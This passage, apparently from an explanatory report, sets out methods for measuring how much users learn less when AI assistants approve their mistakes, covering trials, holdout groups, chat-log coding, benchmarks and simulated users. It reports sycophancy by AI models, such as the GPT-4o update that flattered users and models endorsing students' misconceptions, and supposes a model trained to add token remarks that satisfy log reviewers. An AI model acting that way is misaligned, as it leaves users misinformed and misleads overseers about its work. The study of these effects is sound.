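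People who paid the lower price asked for 6.7 hints on average, compared with 3.3 at the higher price. The researchers call this difference significant, but they used a one-sided test with a 10% threshold. The usual two-sided test would give a p of about 0.14. From the first phase to the last, people without AI sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive hints by 1.66 and those with cheap hints by 1.32. The difference between people without AI and those with cheap hints was significant by the same one-sided test, but the two-sided p was about 0.2. Accuracy in the final phase did not differ detectably between the groups. The clearest difference was in time. People who had had cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people without AI and 87 for those who had had expensive hints.

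Applying the formula to the two prices gives a loss of about 0.1 objects per minute for each extra hint (0.34 divided by 3.3). This number means very little, because the margin of error on the difference in hints runs from about one fewer to eight more. If the price barely changed how many hints people asked for, the formula divides by a number close to zero and can produce an effect of any size. The price might also have affected people in other ways. Someone who sees that help is expensive may work harder on every puzzle, even those where they would never have asked for a hint.

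The sample was small, with 124 people left after exclusions. At least 33 of the 82 who could buy hints never did. Wu and colleagues also removed eight people whose reports of their AI use didn't match the records, and removing them carries the same risk as the exclusions in the first fractions experiment.

They found a stronger association between how people worked and how much they learned. Those who spent a larger share of the time thinking before they asked for a hint improved more, but the researchers didn't randomize thinking time. An experiment could test whether it matters by making a random half of participants wait two minutes before each hint. The price of hints doesn't measure the effect of validation either, because the hints were always correct and never approved anyone's answer.

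### Keeping some users on the old model

A developer can randomize which users get a new assistant. Suppose a company has a new model that approves fewer mistakes. It could release the model to a random 5% of users in the first week, 25% in the third and everyone in the sixth. Until the sixth week, users with and without the new model otherwise differ only by chance, so the company can compare them without assuming parallel trends. After that, there is no comparison group, and six weeks may be too short to measure the full effect, since the exam losses in China took about six months to reach their full size.

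The company could instead stop at 95% and keep the remaining 50,000 users, chosen at random, on the old model for a year as a *holdout group*. Apart from validation, the two models should be as similar as possible, and both groups should get the same new features and fixes on the same days. Otherwise the comparison will mix the effect of less validation with the effect of a faster or more capable assistant. Where people work closely together, the company should assign whole classes or teams to the same model, because a student whose mistake the new model corrects may pass the correction on to a friend using the old one.

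Some users will also use other companies' assistants, which may correct a mistake that the old model approved. The result then shows how much difference this company's model makes to people who have other sources of help. This helps the company decide which model to release, but the difference is probably smaller than the effect of validation on someone who relies on one assistant.

The justification for keeping some people on a model that approves more mistakes is that the company doesn't yet know whether the new model teaches people more, and correction could discourage some of them. But the company should leave medical and other dangerous questions out of the comparison and correct errors on those questions for everybody. It should also decide in advance what result would end the holdout early.

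The company would still have to test what people know without the assistant. Its records cover what users write with help, and short-term product tests usually measure whether users like the replies, which can favour the model that approves more. Suppose that after six months, 90% of the new model's users hand in reports without the 4% error, compared with 40% of the old model's users. Most of that 50-point gap could disappear once users work without the assistant, because the new model may have been correcting the same sentence every month for people who never learned why it was wrong.

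With users' permission, the company could search chats from before the release to find people who had made the error. It would use only these earlier chats because the new model may change which mistakes people reveal. After six months, it would invite the same proportion of these people from the new-model and old-model groups to judge new sentences about p-values without an assistant. If 30% of the new-model group and 22% of the old-model group answer correctly, the missed correction is 8 percentage points.

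The invitations should also go to people who have stopped using the assistant. Some users will leave because they dislike being corrected, and they may be the ones who learned least. If the company tested only those who stayed, the new model would seem to teach more than it does.

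## What ratings, chat logs and simulated users can show

Trials and holdout groups take months and need participants to return for a test. Companies have quicker and easier methods, such as user ratings, chat logs, tests of the model and conversations with simulated users. None of these methods measures what a person knows afterwards without the assistant. But companies can use chat logs to measure how often an assistant approves mistakes in ordinary use, which a trial can't. Combining that rate with trial results gives an estimate of how many corrections people miss.

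### Ratings and feelings of learning

A rating records whether a user liked a reply when they read it. OpenAI learned how misleading ratings can be in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

During training, a scoring system rates the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, for this update, the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. It had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that adding their ratings, along with other changes, weakened the part of the score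 that had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's prepared test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage with other people's. Those users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' reactions when it decided to release the model.

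The A/B test had measured only whether people liked the model. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good. It also decided to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes may reduce how often the assistant approves mistakes, but none measures what users learn.

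Ratings of Claude have a similar bias. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find chats that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among chats that users had submitted with feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the experiments on personal conflicts, where people preferred the validating model.

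Asking people how much they learned can also favour the option that taught them less. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to one of two rooms. In one room, students tried to solve problems in small groups before the instructor gave the solution. In the other, they listened to a polished lecture with the same handouts and solutions. The rooms swapped methods for the next class. After each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after group problem-solving than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

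Of the 17 students the researchers interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures. Ten worried that nobody would correct their mistakes, though the instructor had given a full solution to every problem. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students took a smooth explanation as a sign that they were learning and effort as a sign that they weren't. If so, a student whose assistant approves the 4% sentence may feel they learned more than a student who has to work out why it is wrong.

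Researchers can't just reverse the ratings, because the bias doesn't always run this way. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, another randomized trial, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They may have been better at judging their own learning, since they already had degrees and a year of medical school. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found a difference in the same direction as at Harvard. In classes with a lot of group work, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But this was a survey of existing classes, which may have differed in other ways.

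Missed corrections are even harder for users to report. The Harvard students had at least seen the material they were judging, but a user whose 4% sentence the assistant approved has never seen the right definition. If a survey asks whether the assistant overlooked any mistakes, this user will answer no, just like a user who made none, because recognizing the mistake requires the knowledge the user missed. That is probably why most students in *Invisible Saboteurs* noticed no difference in how agreeable the two chatbots were.

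*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed the assistant agreeing too readily by drawing on what they already knew, checking other sources or asking again while pretending to be someone else. Each method relies on information that the original reply lacked. So people who complain that an assistant approved a mistake have usually found the correction elsewhere, and a count of complaints leaves out everyone who hasn't.

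### Counting approved mistakes in chat logs

Chat logs record what users wrote and how the assistant replied. To count approved mistakes, a coder could first read only the user's message and mark any statement that a reliable source shows to be wrong, since a confident reply might persuade the coder that the user was right. The coder would then read the reply and record whether the assistant corrected the error, approved it openly or left it alone while helping with something else. A second coder should repeat part of the work independently.

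Most automated measures skip the first step. Conlon and Schwardmann had Claude Sonnet 4 rate their chats from 1 to 9 for agreement and for flattery. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, language models rated the assistant's side of 838 conversations on eight items. Anthropic used a classifier that checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly (quoted in Willison, 2026). The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

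These measures describe how agreeable an assistant is, but an assistant that agrees with a user who is right hasn't withheld a correction. Many questions about spirituality also have no checkable answer, so the 38% can't be a rate of missed corrections.

Even a careful coder can't tell from a chat log what the user went on to believe. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude chats and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000. They mostly measured the *potential* for harm because the logs seldom showed what users valued or did. The exceptions included users who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it. But a user who still believes the 4% definition has no reason to come back and report a mistake.

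Checkable errors may also be so rare that even a good classifier miscounts them badly. Suppose 20,000 of a million chats contain an error, and a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 19,000 chats with an error and 9,800 without one, so about a third of the flagged chats are false alarms. The company would estimate that 2.9% of chats contain an error when the true figure is 2%. To correct the estimate, people need to check random samples of both the flagged and unflagged chats, with the users' permission.

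### Replaying the message to another model

Once researchers have found the errors, they can send the same messages to a model that validates less and see how many it corrects. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a similar method for personal advice. The company tested a newer Claude model on real conversations that people had shared through the feedback button, and calls this stress-testing. People who press that button may not be typical users.

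Researchers should replay all the errors on both models. Replaying only those the old model approved exaggerates the improvement, because assistants' replies vary and the old model might correct some of those errors on a second try. Suppose the old model approved 400 of 1,000 errors and the new one corrects 300 of those 400, an apparent improvement of 300. On a second try, the old model might correct 100 of the 400 but approve 100 of the 600 it had corrected before, so it would still approve about 400. The new model might approve 50 of those 600 as well as the remaining 100 of the 400, or 150 in total. The improvement across all 1,000 errors would then be about 250.

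The replay should stop at the assistant's first reply to the error, because the user's next message was a response to the old model. After a correction, the user might have argued, asked for an explanation or left. Replay can show what the assistant could have said, but not what the user would have learned from it.

### Testing models on prepared mistakes

Developers can test how a new model handles people's mistakes before anyone uses it by writing the mistakes in advance. Kasneci and Kasneci did this with a test called EduFrameTrap. Its 360 misconceptions, written by one language model and checked by another, cover six subjects, including physics, economics and biology. In each conversation, a student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes for agreement, and the tutor gives a second reply, which is the only one scored.

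The student pushes the tutor by defending the mistake with advanced jargon that doesn't apply at their level, saying that their notes agree with them, or asking the tutor not to tell them they're wrong. Each kind of pressure comes at three levels of confidence, which makes nine versions of each misconception. The main results come from 252 of the misconceptions. The table shows how often each model ended up endorsing or blurring the mistake.

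| How the student pushed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Notes or another authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea for reassurance | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude have almost equal overall rates, but a developer who tested only with jargon would prefer GPT-5.2, and one who tested only with pleas would prefer Claude.

The rates also depend on the judge. The same two models acted as judges, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as failures, while Claude flagged 14.1% of them. GPT-5.2 also missed most of Claude's failures, so it was probably lenient in general, not just towards itself. The judges disagreed on 530 of the 4,529 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 and classed 520 as failures.

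They also checked 98 replies on which the judges agreed, and found 10 failures that both judges had passed. If both judges missed failures at that rate throughout, the true failure rate is about 23% rather than 14%, though with only 98 replies checked it could be anywhere from about 19% to 29%. People therefore need to read some of the replies that both judges pass.

Every student in this test is wrong and pushes back, so the 14% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary chats. A student who got a correction in the tutor's first reply might also remember it even if the second reply takes it back. Kasneci and Kasneci say they haven't shown any harm to learning. Newer models have replaced both models they tested, but a developer can quickly run the same conversations on a new one.

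### Conversations with simulated users

Unlike a prepared test with a fixed script, a simulated user can respond to what the assistant says. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to play the user in 48,540 conversations with ten models. Another model judged each conversation on one of 809 criteria, such as whether the assistant encouraged the user to reason independently. The assistants showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for them, and avoided harmful ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where these figures were 45.9% and 16.3%.

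In at least some of these failures, the assistant gave the student the answer. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked for a thesis and an outline, and the assistant ended up writing the whole essay. So a low score on learning doesn't measure how often assistants approve mistakes. The simulated users also had instructions to make the assistant fail, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates as rates in ordinary use.

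Their reviewers found the simulated user at least somewhat realistic in 81% of the conversations they sampled. But they were judging how the user talked, and a simulated student can talk like a real one without learning like one. The model playing a student with the 4% belief can probably already give the right definition. After a correction, it may accept the definition at once or keep giving confused answers because its instructions say to. Researchers can't tell from either response how many real students would remember the correction.

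In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, the simulated user is a set of equations. The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user states one of the claims, choosing it with a probability equal to their current belief in it, and the chatbot answers with a piece of evidence. An impartial reply gives real evidence, which favours the true claim 60% of the time. A sycophantic reply gives whatever evidence best supports the claim the user just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.

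The user takes all the evidence as real, so each piece multiplies the odds of the claim it favours by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The user becomes 99% sure of a claim, which means odds of 99 to 1, after seeing 12 more pieces of evidence for it than against it, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Fewer than 1% of users become this sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, compared with half when the chatbot is always sycophantic. Across 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, the rate was already clearly higher when 10% of replies were sycophantic, even with a chatbot that could only choose among true facts.

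A simulation can test both chatbots on the same user, so it reveals both potential outcomes. But those outcomes depend on the researchers' assumptions. They chose the 60% as a plausible value and did not measure it. If each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 1.2 instead of 1.5, the user would reach 99% only after seeing 26 more pieces of evidence for the claim than against it. Real users also forget, lose interest and ask their friends. The simulation shows that sycophancy could mislead even a perfect reasoner, but it doesn't measure how many people sycophancy misleads.

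A simulated learner would be much more useful if it could predict the results of trials with people. Researchers could start with Corbett and Tangen's study, in which the effect of a correction shrank by almost half over two months. A good simulation should reproduce both that decline and the fall in belief among people who received no correction. Since a language model may have been trained on the published results, a stronger test is to record its predictions for a new trial before anyone sees the data.

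The simulation has to predict the difference between the groups as well as the overall average. Suppose 40% of students answer correctly two weeks after a correction and 10% after approval. A simulation that predicts 25% for both has the right overall average but misses the effect. For developers who only want to choose between wordings of a correction, the simulation would only need to rank the wordings in the same order as a trial with people. A simulation that works for errors about p-values may not work for errors in chemistry, so researchers would need to check it on several kinds of error.

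### Combining chat logs with a trial

Suppose a company codes a sample of its logs and estimates that 2% of one million chats contain a checkable error and that the assistant approves 40% of those errors. In the original p-value example, approval cost 40 percentage points on a test two weeks later. If every error were like that one, the company could multiply:

*1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 8,000 approved errors*

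*8,000 × 0.40 = 3,200 missed corrections*

With only the logs, we would have the 8,000 but couldn't tell how many of those users would have learned from a correction. We need the trial for that, but its 40 points don't show how often the situation arises. The ranges in this table are invented, as are the estimates.

| Factor | Estimate | Method that supplies it | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
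| Chats with a checkable error | 2% | Coding chat logs | 1% to 4% |
| Errors the assistant approves | 40% | Coding chat logs | 32% to 50% |
| Loss for each approved error | 40 points | Trial with a delayed unaided test | 25 to 64 points |

Multiplying the three lowest values gives 800 missed corrections, and multiplying the three highest gives 12,800. All three estimates are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. Each range runs from the estimate divided by some number to the estimate multiplied by it, and the numbers are 2, 1.25 and 1.6. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the number for the product is:

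*exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.6)²)) ≈ 2.4*

The plausible range is therefore about 1,300 to 7,600. Learning the exact approval rate would barely narrow this, to between 1,400 and 7,400. Learning exactly how many chats contain an error would narrow it to between 1,900 and 5,400, so the company should spend its next month of coding on that count.

A more serious problem with this calculation is that the logs and the trial may cover different kinds of mistakes. Suppose only 2,000 of the 8,000 approved errors are misunderstandings like the one about p-values, and the other 6,000 are wrong dates and names, where approval lowers learning by 10 points because even people who are corrected soon forget. The total is then 800 + 600 = 1,400 missed corrections. The company should sort the errors into types, run a trial on the most common ones, and multiply the number of errors of each type by the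 effect measured for that type. A simulated learner that had passed the tests above could provide estimates for the types nobody has tested on people.

The company also has to count each user's error only once. If people ask about the same paragraph in two chats on average, the 8,000 approvals involve 4,000 errors. The estimate then falls by half, provided the second approval does no further damage.

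The 3,200 is the loss compared with an assistant that corrects every error, which no company has. Replay gives a more realistic comparison. In the example above, the new model approved 15% of errors instead of 40%, so it would correct 5,000 more of the 20,000. If 40% of those corrections last, switching models would add 2,000 lasting corrections. For a model that nobody has used yet, a developer could estimate the approval rate from a test like EduFrameTrap, but should first check on older models how the test's rates compare with those in real chats. Ratings don't measure any of the factors in this calculation, though they may help predict how many users would leave an assistant that corrects them.

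After one trial, the company could update its estimate every month from the logs. If the approval rate fell from 40% to 20%, the estimate would fall from 3,200 to 1,600. But this assumes that a correction still teaches as much as it did in the trial. If the company trains its model to score well when coders review the logs, the model may add a short remark about the error that satisfies the coder but that most users skip. Training on thumbs-up ratings caused a similar problem with GPT-4o. The company should repeat the trial whenever it changes how the assistant corrects people.

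## Planning a study large enough to see the loss

If a trial of the p-value example enrols everyone, the average loss will be smaller than the loss among users who show the assistant the error, because most users never do. Suppose 1,000 people use a correcting assistant and 1,000 use an ordinary one. In each group, 30% hold the 4% belief, and half of those state it in their draft. The ordinary assistant validates the error 60% of the time and corrects it otherwise. As before, a correction works for 40% of the people who receive it. For simplicity, suppose nobody else changes their mind.

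| Users in each group of 1,000 | Right answers, correcting assistant | Right answers, ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 700 who already know the definition | 700 | 700 |
| 150 who hold the error but never state it | 0 | 0 |
| 150 who hold the error and state it | 60 | 24 |
| All 1,000 | 760 (76.0%) | 724 (72.4%) |

The average loss is 3.6 percentage points (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40). Among the 150 people who stated the error, the loss is 24 points (40% versus 16%). Both figures reflect the same 36 missing right answers, but the 24-point gap is far easier to detect.

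### How many people each version needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% *power*, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is as large as they expect. They also usually test at the 5% level, which gives the trial a 5% chance of showing a difference if there is none.

Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the true shares of right answers in two groups of *n* people. The observed gap varies by chance from trial to trial, with a standard error of:

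*√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)*

A gap counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to pass that line, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Detecting a difference between 76.0% and 72.4% requires 7.85 × 0.3822 / 0.036², or 2,315 people per group. Detecting a difference between 40% and 16% requires 7.85 × 0.3744 / 0.24², or 52 people per group.

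*The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a study of older hospital patients, used the same formula with 1.64 in place of 1.96. That value suits a one-sided test, which detects a difference in only one direction, and would reduce the 52 to 41. The two-sided test is safer here because a correction could backfire.

These are the numbers of people who must take the final test. If 20% drop out, researchers have to divide by 0.8, so 52 becomes 65 and 2,315 becomes 2,894. Trattner points out that this gives the right number only on average, so a trial that recruits exactly 65 per group could easily finish with fewer than 52.

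Enrolling only people whom the choice of assistant can affect is called *enrichment*. It saves less work than it might appear to from these numbers, because only 15% of people hold the error and state it. To find 130 of them for two groups, researchers would have to screen about 870 people. Without enrichment, they would have to recruit 5,788, which is still 6.7 times as many. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021) give the general rule for online experiments in *Zero to Hero*. The saving is roughly 1 divided by the share of people whom the change can affect, so it is 20-fold if that share is 5%. They then multiply the effect on those people by their share to get the average effect for everyone. Here, an effect of 24 points becomes an average of 3.6.

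A company testing two models on its own users could find the relevant people another way. For each message a user writes, it could generate the other model's reply in the background, then analyse only the cases where the two replies differ. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, illustrate this method with an online shop testing two ways of ordering product pictures. Generating the unseen output every time takes a lot of computing, so they checked only a random sample. In a real experiment, this still cut the standard error by 36%, about as much as having 2.5 times the data would. As in a replay, the company should compare only each model's first reply to the user's error.

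The plan depends heavily on the 60%. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Instructions also make a large difference. Naveed and Fain tested how well a model kept to its answers when challenged, and its final accuracy was 59.6% in the baseline version, 81.9% with an objective persona and 8.7% with a strongly sycophantic one.

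Newer models may validate fewer errors. If a model validated 20% of them, the gap among people who state the error would be 8 points, and the trial would need about 560 people per group instead of 52. Researchers should show the assistant about a hundred real paragraphs before the trial and plan with the validation rate they find.

### What enrichment leaves out

The 15% comes from screening, and it will be higher than in ordinary use if the researchers told people to explain what the p-value means. An enriched trial also can't show how an assistant affects people who make the error but don't state it. Those people might benefit from an assistant that asks what they think a p-value is.

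The trial also cannot show how the correcting assistant affects people who already know the right definition. If it talked 5% of the 700 knowledgeable users out of that definition, the 35 right answers lost would cancel almost all of the 36 gained. Researchers should check for this in a separate sample of such people.

### Adding questions and comparisons

Asking each person more questions makes their score more reliable, so the study needs fewer people, but three answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of three people. If every pair of questions has a correlation of *r*, averaging *k* of them multiplies the required number of people by (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. With three questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is two thirds, so the required number falls from 52 to 35. The formula assumes that all three questions show the same 24-point gap. Adding a harder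 question, such as the one about the suspect in court, could shrink the average gap and cancel this reduction.

All of these questions concern one misconception. To draw conclusions about errors in general, researchers need to test many different errors, and adding people can't make up for testing only one. Trattner recommends simulating the trial with different numbers of people and items, because a simple formula can't handle both.

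Extra comparisons raise the chance of a false alarm. Three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one when no real differences exist. Dividing the 5% threshold by three corrects for this but raises the required sample size by about a third, from 52 to 69. Researchers can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the rest as secondary.

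The main comparison is between the ordinary and correcting assistants, but the gap between the ordinary assistant and no assistant is smaller, so it determines the size of the trial. Suppose 5% of people with no assistant find the error on their own, while validation stops people from looking for it, so the ordinary assistant's figure stays at 16%.

| People enrolled | Comparison | Expected right answers | Needed at the final test, per group | Recruits per group with 20% dropout |
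|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Correcting and ordinary | 76.0% and 72.4% | 2,315 | 2,894 |
| Those who state the error | Correcting and ordinary | 40% and 16% | 52 | 65 |
| Those who state the error | Ordinary and none | 16% and 5% | 118 | 148 |

The trial would screen about 3,000 people to enrol 450, with 150 in each of three groups. If 120 people per group finish, the power to detect the 24-point gap rises to about 99%.

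### From enrolment to the final test

The researchers screen people before anyone has an assistant. People answer a few questions about p-values and write a short paragraph about a result with p = 0.04. The researchers enrol those who hold the 4% belief and use it in the paragraph, then assign them at random.

One group shows the paragraph to the ordinary assistant. Another shows it to the same model, instructed to point out and explain errors. The third revises the paragraph alone for the same length of time. The researchers use one fixed version of the model throughout and keep all the conversations. Two weeks later, everyone takes the unaided test, and the main result is the share who judge both sentences about the sleeping pill correctly.

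Before enrolling anyone, the researchers should *preregister* the trial by filing a dated plan that they can't later change unnoticed. The plan should name the main comparison and question, the number of people, the exclusions, how missing answers will be treated, and which results would count as showing a loss or no loss that matters. Otherwise, a team that finds nothing on the sleeping pill question could make the court question its main result. Plans can change for good reasons, but readers should be able to see the changes. Batista and Griffiths, for example, reported two. They had planned to exclude people with incomplete data, but recovered partial answers because completion rates differed between their groups. They also scored the answers with a cheaper AI model than the one they had planned to use.

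A computer can score the sentence judgments, so nobody's expectations can affect the scores. If the test also asks people to explain a p-value in their own words, the scorers shouldn't know which assistant each person used. The researchers should remove remarks that reveal this, such as "the assistant told me I was wrong", before scoring. If an AI model does the scoring, people should check a random sample of its scores from each group. The analyst can work with groups labelled A, B and C until decisions about unclear answers are final.

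### When more people leave one group

Unequal dropout can make an effect appear where there is none. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that dropout in online experiments is common and often differs between conditions. Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes one of their examples, in which one group had to justify their views on gun control in writing and another had nothing to write. In the writing group, 36% quit, most of them opponents of gun control. Nobody quit the other group. The people who stayed in the writing group were more supportive of gun control, which made it look as if writing had changed their minds.

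In the p-value trial, the correcting assistant could look better than it is if people who dislike being corrected skip the second session.

Researchers can find out how much damage missing people could do by filling in the most extreme answers they might have given. In the rule-discovery study by Batista and Griffiths, 16.1% of final confidence ratings were missing from the group that saw random sequences, but only 1.8% from the group that saw sequences confirming their guess. Among those who gave a rating, the average changes in confidence were −56.8 and +9.5 points, a difference of 66.3. On the 0–100 scale, nobody's confidence could change by more than 100 points either way. The difference is smallest if everyone missing from the random group would have gained 100 points and everyone missing from the confirming group would have lost 100:

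*random: 0.839 × (−56.8) + 0.161 × 100 = −31.6*

*confirming: 0.982 × 9.5 + 0.018 × (−100) = 7.5*

The difference would then be 39 points, or 75 under the opposite assumptions. Missing ratings therefore can't explain the result, although they make its size uncertain.

Few results pass this test. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were usually too wide to be useful. In the p-value trial, suppose 30 of the 150 people in each group drop out, and 48 of the remaining 120 are right after the correcting assistant and 19 after the ordinary one. If everyone missing from the correcting group would have been wrong and everyone missing from the ordinary group would have been right, the totals are 48 and 49, and the loss disappears. Under the opposite assumptions, the loss is 39 percentage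 points.

Equal dropout therefore doesn't guarantee a safe result. With a 24-point gap, the worst-case bound stays above zero only if dropout is below about 19% in both groups. This is achievable, since 474 of the 552 people in the study that Trattner describes came back after about eight days, a dropout of 14%. At that rate in both groups here, the loss would be at least 6 points even in the worst case.

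A milder method, called *Lee bounds*, removes people from the group where more returned until the two return rates match. It assumes that the correcting assistant might drive people away but never makes anyone return who would otherwise have left. Suppose 120 people return after using the correcting assistant and 48 of them (40%) answer correctly, while 135 return after using the ordinary one and 22 of them answer correctly. Removing 15 people who answered incorrectly from the ordinary group leaves 22 correct out of 120, or 18%. Removing 15 who answered correctly instead leaves 7 out of 120, or 6%. The loss is between 22 and 34 percentage points among people who would have returned whichever assistant they had.

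*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment with heavy, unequal dropout. On one task, the estimated effect was −4.96 points, and the bounds were entirely negative, from −7.01 to −3.34. On another, the estimate was +0.77, but the bounds ran from −1.58 to +1.90, so the effect could have been positive or negative.

The US Office of Population Affairs (OPA, 2023) uses a simpler rule for the studies it reviews. If 10% of people drop out overall, the rates in the two groups may differ by up to about 6 percentage points, and if 30% drop out, by up to about 4. The confidence ratings in the rule-discovery study would easily fail this test, with a 14-point difference and only 8% missing overall, although the worst-case bound shows that the result still holds. A rule like this is useful for planning, but the bounds are more informative about a particular result.

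Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it afterward. Zhou and Fishbach roughly halved dropout with two instructions, one of which told people it was important not to quit midway. In a two-session trial, researchers could also pay most of the fee after the second session and send the same reminders to every group.

### Correcting everyone's error

Researchers in this trial know that people are wrong and let some of them stay wrong for two weeks. They also know that the ordinary assistant will validate many of the errors, although they don't write its replies. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* explains that ethics codes allow deception only when no honest alternative would work. The codes also require researchers to tell people about the deception afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Online participants who close the browser early never see this explanation.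 The researchers should therefore get permission at enrolment to contact everyone later, and send the correction to everyone, including people who dropped out.

The researchers should also send the correction to the people they didn't enrol. Screening 3,000 people would identify about 900 who hold the 4% belief, but only 450 of them would enter the trial. The other 450 would be excluded because they left the belief out of a paragraph they wrote. The researchers would still know about their error from the screening questions, and shouldn't leave it uncorrected.

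If a correction works for only 40% of people, one message won't be enough. After the final test, the researchers should explain the definition, ask a new question, and explain again in different words to anyone who gets it wrong.

Some people can't wait two weeks for a correction, and Trattner warns against postponing a necessary one just to keep the results clean. Someone who is about to submit a thesis or analyse a medical trial should get the correction at screening and stay out of the study. This makes the study a little less representative, but delaying the correction could put a false statement into somebody's published work.

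People who withdraw their data count as missing, and the researchers should include them in the bounds. People may well be more likely to withdraw if they learn that the assistant approved their mistake.

### Reading the result

Suppose that, as planned, 120 people finish in each group, and 40% answer correctly after using the correcting assistant, compared with 16% after the ordinary one. The loss would be 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 35. If 15% of all users hold and state the error, that interval corresponds to 2 to 5 fewer correct answers per 100 users.

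A smaller trial might give a less clear result. Suppose it has 52 people in each group, and 17 are right after the correcting assistant and 11 after the ordinary one. The gap is 11.5 points, with an interval from −5 to 28, which includes both no loss and the full 24 points that the researchers expected. Because the gap is not significant, many reports would say that the ordinary assistant had no effect on learning. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends reporting the interval and calling the data inconclusive.

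To show that any loss is too small to matter, researchers have to say beforehand how large a loss would matter. An *equivalence test* then checks whether the data rule out a loss that large. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual method, which is a pair of one-sided tests. One checks whether the true gap could be as high as the upper margin, and the other whether it could be as low as the lower margin. If researchers can reject both possibilities, they conclude that the gap is too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the margins. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

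Researchers have to choose the margin themselves, because no formula can supply it. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what result would change a decision. A university might decide that a loss of less than 10 points among students who state the error, which is 1.5 points among all students, would not justify switching assistants. It has to decide this before seeing the data, because afterward anyone could choose a margin wide enough to fit the result. Batista and Griffiths based theirs on the spread of results in one of their groups, so it came from the data and was unrelated to how large a difference would matter.

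If there is truly no gap and 40% of both groups answer correctly, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points requires:

*n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.10² ≈ 410 people per group*

The calculation uses 1.28 instead of 0.84 because chance can push the interval past either margin. With 20% dropout, the trial needs about 515 recruits per group, and a 5-point margin would require four times as many. The planned trial, with 120 finishers per group, could easily detect a 24-point loss but could almost never show that there was no loss. A company that wants to claim its assistant doesn't reduce users' learning should therefore pay for the larger trial.

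Suppose 412 people finish in each group, and 39% answer correctly after using the correcting assistant, compared with 37% after using the ordinary one. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 8 points, inside the margins, so the university can conclude that any loss is smaller than it cares about. If the interval had run from 1 to 12, the university would have evidence of a loss but couldn't tell whether it was large enough to matter. The university should also use the group with no assistant to check that the correction taught people something.

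### How many people lost something

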